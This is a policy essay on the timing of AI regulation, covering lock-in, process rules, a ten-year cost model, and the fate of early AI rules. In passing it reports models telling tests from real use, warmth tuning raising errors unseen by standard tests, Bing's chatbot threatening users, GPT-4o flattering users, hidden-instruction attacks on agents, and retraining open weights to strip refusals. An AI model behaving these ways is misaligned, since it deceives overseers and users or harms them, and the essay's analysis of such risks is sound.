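Supporters of early rules for AI expect the choices AI companies are making now to become hard to change, as they believe early choices about the internet and social media did. Their case depends on three premises about how technologies develop, and on the assumption that an early rule would regulate the right thing. The histories only partly support each of these.

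### How the argument for early rules fares

One premise is that early designs attract users, businesses and revenue. This happened in every history, but the design that people later objected to was often a newer one. Facebook already had more than 300 million users when it ranked its feed and opened its profiles to outsiders. Similarly, ChatGPT had no advertisements when it launched in November 2022, and its maker, OpenAI, introduced them in 2026. A 2022 rule would have prevented this only if it had covered what the company might do once it was large, and such a rule is harder to write than one about an existing product.

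Supporters also say that investment and habits make a design hard to change. This is true of internet addresses and email, where thousands of independent operators had to switch. Where one company owned the design, the change was usually quick and most of the delay was legal. Apple fought in court over links to cheaper prices for nearly five years, then rewrote its American guidelines within a day. Most AI products have a single owner, so this claim applies better to the standards that AI companies share than to their assistants.

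The histories are most mixed on whether harms become apparent only late. Bellovin described faked email in 1989 and internet engineers prohibited third-party cookies in 1997, before either had done most of its damage. They knew about the problems but could not make anyone comply. By contrast, Facebook had been ranking its feed for more than ten years before researchers had good experimental evidence on whether ranked feeds change political opinions.

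ARPA chose the right target when it made its network adopt TCP/IP, but the US government chose the wrong one when it told its agencies to buy OSI products. The cookie rule also had the right target, but it was voluntary and the main browser makers ignored it. These cases are too few to give a success rate, but they are a good reason not to assume it is close to 100%.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology becomes harder to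 control over time, and the evidence dilemma adds the harm that occurs while policymakers wait.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their account of why evidence arrives slowly matters for policy. Part of the problem is scientific, because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave afterwards, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In one study, training language models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks such as correcting false beliefs, but barely changed their scores on standard tests.

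Companies also keep much of what they know to themselves. Facebook tested an unranked feed in 2018, but the public learned of the test only in 2021, from leaked documents. A regulator who waited during those three years would have learned nothing from it. Advice to wait for more evidence about AI therefore has to include a way for governments to get that evidence.

### Rules that produce evidence

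Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) draw the same conclusion in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and base a proposal on it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

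They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess the risks. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required independent risk assessments. As an example of what happens without such rules, they describe how Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023 and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause.

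Casper and colleagues were responding to calls for "evidence-based AI policy", which they compare to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' demands for more proof. One of their targets was a 2024 article in which 17 academics, including Rishi Bommasani, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later included a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. The undisclosed affiliations are a good reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

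The two sides have since moved closer together. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues count historical cases, modelling and simulations as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened, and recommend policies that generate more evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also calls for reporting by the leading developers.

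Process rules still depend on early guesses, since a law has to define which models it covers. Many rules do this by the computing power used to train a model. Casper and colleagues defend this as a rough measure, arguing that the worst outcome of a reporting rule is some unnecessary paperwork, but they consider only the models that a threshold covers by mistake. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, and officials may then wrongly believe they are monitoring the most advanced models.

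The quality of the evidence is a further difficulty. Belli notes that the two most meaningful laws on AI testing, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, depend mainly on companies assessing themselves. The company chooses the method and decides what counts as harmful behaviour. Chatbots are also harder for outsiders to check than social networks, because only the user and the provider can see a conversation, while anyone can study public posts.

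### When delay multiplies the damage

Casper and colleagues would let a government postpone substantive rules. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that even this delay is a mistake for some risks, because the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border works best before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is. Once the disease is everywhere, better information comes too late to be of much use.

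The argument depends on how costs grow. Suppose a fault in an AI system does 1 unit of damage in its first month and the damage doubles every month, while a safeguard that prevents it costs 2 units a month. After six months the damage totals 63 and the safeguard has cost 12. After a year the totals are 4,095 and 24. Even if the fault has only a 1% chance of existing, the safeguard is worth having over a year, since the expected damage without it is about 41.

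Harm on the platforms rarely grew like this. The nearest example is the Morris worm, which programmers countered within days. Harm from feeds and tracking built up over years, so a year's delay added roughly a year's harm. Kolt and colleagues accept that the difference matters. They want regulators to consider how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, and they consider a system in a closed environment less dangerous than one that controls, for example, a water supply. Their argument is therefore strong for AI in critical infrastructure but is of little help in deciding when to regulate advertising in a chatbot.

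### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues also collect statements from the people they disagree with. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, the test Mueller also endorses. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate.

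Marginal risk is a sensible test of a single product, but it can mislead when applied to a series of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. If each new model raises a risk by 5% over the model before it, no single release looks alarming, yet the risk doubles after about 15 releases. The point about probability is stronger, but it applies in both directions, because someone who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe also cannot know that it is low enough to ignore.

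The better argument for waiting is that early rules can do lasting damage. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, when few people had used a network. Read literally, it allowed people to be imprisoned for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. The Supreme Court did not narrow the Act until 2021, and it still affects new technology. In November 2025 Amazon relied on it to sue Perplexity, an AI company whose software agent shopped on Amazon's site for its users.

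The same Act let the government convict Morris, so it was useful even though it was too broad. Rules that are partly right may be the hardest to correct, because people who benefit from the good part resist reopening the whole rule.

### A ten-year example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the cost of changing a rule and the cost of changing a design. Suppose the right rule for some AI product is worth 10 a year to society and a wrong rule costs 5 a year. A government that acts now has an even chance of choosing the right rule. If it chooses wrongly, it discovers the mistake after five years and replaces the rule at a cost of R. A government that waits five years finds the right rule, but by then the design has become entrenched and undoing it costs D. Over ten years:

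- act now and choose rightly: 10 × 10 = 100
- act now and choose wrongly: 5 × (−5) − R + 5 × 10 = 25 − R
- act now, on average: 62.5 − R/2
- wait: 5 × 10 − D = 50 − D

| Cost of replacing a wrong rule (R) | Cost of undoing the design (D) | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 50 | Act now |
| 40 | 0 | 42.5 | 50 | Wait |
| 10 | 30 | 57.5 | 20 | Act now |
| 40 | 30 | 42.5 | 20 | Act now |

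Acting now is better whenever R is less than 25 + 2D. D counts double because a government that waits always loses D, while one that acts now loses R only half the time. If R is more than 75, the government does better to keep a wrong rule than to replace it, and acting now is then worth 25 on average. So if D is above 25, acting now is better however hard the rule is to change.

Supporters of early rules talk mostly about D and their critics mostly about R, but the right timing depends on both. An argument for acting early or for waiting needs evidence about the lock-in of rules as well as the lock-in of designs.

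The comparison also depends on how likely the early rule is to be right. If the chance is only one in four, acting now is worth 43.75 − 0.75R, so waiting is better whenever D is below 6.25, even if replacing a wrong rule involves no loss (R = 0).

The example also suggests how much a process rule is worth. Suppose a government begins with a disclosure rule that costs 1 a year, and learns the right rule from the disclosures after two years instead of five. If undoing a two-year-old design costs two-fifths of D, the total is 80 − 2 − 0.4D = 78 − 0.4D, which is higher than both alternatives in every row of the table. Getting the answer just six months earlier would be enough to beat waiting. But if companies disclose only what suits them and the answer still takes five years, the government does worse than if it had simply waited, because it has also spent 5 on the disclosure rule. Casper and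 colleagues' proposal therefore depends on whether the disclosures are informative, which is why the lack of independent assessment matters so much.

The example generously assumes that the government is certain to know the right rule after five years and that this rule will stay right.

### What has happened to the first AI rules

The fate of the first AI rules offers some early evidence about R.

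| Rule | Date | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | In force, with some deadlines postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| US export control on Anthropic's newest models | June 2026 | Lifted within weeks |
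| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary, with its first deadline on 31 December |

President Biden's executive order required companies to report to the government on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a more detailed reporting rule under the order, and Casper and colleagues noted that the revocation might stall that rule permanently. Both sides of the debate now support gathering this kind of evidence.

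The order ended because the presidency changed hands, before anyone could have learned whether it worked, so this is not the kind of correction that advocates of waiting have in mind. In the ten-year example, suppose an election removes even the right rule after two years and nothing replaces it. The right rule is then worth 20 instead of 100, and acting now is worth 22.5 − R/2 on average. Waiting is better unless D is above 27.5, even if R is zero. The case for acting early is therefore weaker when rules are too easy to remove, as it is when they are too hard to remove.

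The American and British governments each set up an AI safety institute after an international summit in 2023. Chesterman points out that both institutes were renamed within about two years, and that the 2025 summit replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. The British one is now the AI Security Institute and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both still test models, so the governments changed their emphasis but kept the staff and the expertise.

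California's experience is more favorable to waiting. A year after vetoing SB 1047, and after receiving the California report, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the state put off most of the substantive rules and passed the process rules. Nobody has shown that the year's delay did harm. SB 53 also requires state officials to recommend updates to its main definitions every year from 2027, which follows the report's advice on revising thresholds.

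The EU AI Act is the best candidate for a rule that could become locked in. Kolt and colleagues judge that the Act will be difficult to amend, but it lets the European Commission change certain key provisions without a new law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. But for this change it had to ask the European Parliament and the member states to pass another law.

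One of the Act's assumptions became outdated almost immediately. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Six weeks after the Act came into force on 1 August 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which improve their answers by using more computing power when someone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues say this may make training thresholds less effective. The Commission can revise the threshold, so this mistake should do little harm.

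The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is too recent to judge. Six companies, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump. Their commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Reuters, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, with minimum standards for their controls due a month later.

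Platforms have withdrawn voluntary promises before, as Facebook and Twitter did with researchers' access to data. The accord might also become more rigid, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. If it does, arrangements that six large companies helped to shape would become an early rule for everyone else, and those companies would have little reason to want it changed.

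The executive actions were short-lived, while the two statutes have survived. The oldest of them is little more than two years old, so this is weak evidence that AI rules can be corrected, and no evidence that governments will correct them for good reasons.

### Choices that AI companies are making now

The other half of the calculation is D, the cost of undoing a design. Four current choices resemble ones in the histories.

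| Choice in AI products | Closest history | What changed it there | Likely cost of a late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that companies tune for use and fund with advertising | Engagement feeds | Owners, then laws for minors | Low technically, high in lost revenue |
| Training on users' conversations by default | Privacy defaults | Owners, rivals and European fines | Low for new data, very high for old |
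| Access for personal agents to phones, apps and shops | App store rules | Courts and competition laws | Years of litigation |
| Shared protocols for connecting agents to tools | Email and routing | Large providers, decades later | High once thousands of firms depend on them |

OpenAI has moved toward advertising in ChatGPT, as Google did with its search engine. In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort, and within two years the company was testing it. Belli asks what advertisements a chatbot will show to someone who has just told it something nobody else knows.

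OpenAI has also shown how fast an owner can change an assistant. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered users excessively. The company partly blamed its use of users' approving ratings in training. But when it replaced GPT-4o that August, many users protested at losing a familiar companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers almost immediately. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Habit could matter more for chatbots than it did for feeds, because users may become attached to the assistant itself, whereas people who leave a feed miss their friends.

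That is a reason to look early at how companies tune assistants, especially for children, but not to rush to regulate advertising. A ban on targeted advertising in chatbots would work as well in 2030 as it would now, though it would be harder to pass because the companies would have more revenue to defend.

Defaults on training data have already moved toward sharing more, as Facebook's did. Anthropic did not train its models on ordinary consumers' chats until 2025, when it asked users to choose, with the switch already on. A regulator could reverse such a default in weeks for future conversations, but it could not easily undo past training, because nobody has a reliable way to remove one person's conversations from a model without retraining it. Facebook could hide a profile that it had made public, so an early rule on training data has a value that an early rule on profile settings lacked.

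Personal agents, which send email or buy things for their users, need permission from companies that may have competing agents. A phone maker decides which assistant its buttons open and what an assistant may do inside other apps. Japan's smartphone law has already forced Apple to let iPhone owners there open a rival voice assistant with the side button. Assistants are also becoming gatekeepers. In late 2025 OpenAI began accepting outside developers' apps into ChatGPT, subject to its own review. Few developers objected to Apple's App Store terms in 2008, and the trouble came when they had nowhere else to go. The history of app stores suggests watching for three things that made them hard to leave: compulsory payment systems, bans on mentioning cheaper prices, and apps or data that users cannot take with them.

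The historical case for early action is strongest for shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, sets out how an AI application connects to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. The first version did not specify how a tool should check who was calling it, and the original email protocol similarly had no check on the sender. A revision about four months later added a standard method. Email's engineers took more than 20 years to publish their first such check, and by then millions of servers were in use.

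A harder problem is that an agent reading a web page or an email may follow instructions a stranger has hidden there, because it cannot reliably tell them from its user's instructions. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of these attacks has fallen but remains relatively high. No one has a complete remedy, so a rule mandating one would be premature. But governments and large customers could require easier measures, such as a record of which person or company an agent is acting for, while a few firms can still settle the question among themselves.

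### Steps that nobody can take back

Some choices in AI have no close parallel on the platforms, most clearly the release of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers. Meta could change every Dutch user's feed from its own servers, and the maker of a closed model can likewise repair it for everybody at once. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot change the copies other people run. Websites that host the files can remove them, which stops casual users, but others will have kept copies.

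Safeguards are also easy to remove from models with published weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that someone with harmful aims can retrain such a model to undo its refusals, and that nobody can monitor how they use it. In one study, removing dangerous material from the training data protected against harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also make the model less useful.

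In the ten-year example, a release of this kind makes D so large that a later rule cannot recover the loss. Publishing weights is also irreversible, while a developer that withholds them can still publish them later. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct therefore favours testing a model before release and releasing it to progressively larger groups.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Researchers use open models to find flaws, and people with little money adapt them to languages and tasks that the large companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. An early rule against all open release would thus be wrong for most models, and a rule against releasing only the most capable ones would need a way to identify them.

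The speed of AI improvement makes that harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. At the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Nothing in the histories changed so fast. Facebook's feed did much the same job in 2016 as in 2012, so a regulator could have studied it for four years without its function changing much.

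Rapid progress in AI shortens both the time a government can usefully wait and the time an early rule stays right, so it does not favour either acting early or waiting. Rules that set a goal and let a regulator update the measurements should stay useful longer than rules that fix a number in a statute.

Releases by other developers also limit what withholding weights can achieve. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, and several of the leading open models come from China. One country's rules don't bind developers in another, and a model released in one country is available in the rest. If a developer withheld a dangerous model, somebody else would therefore publish a similar one in less than a year, unless other governments agreed to the same limit. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, for instance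 whether software companies repair the weaknesses that the model can find.
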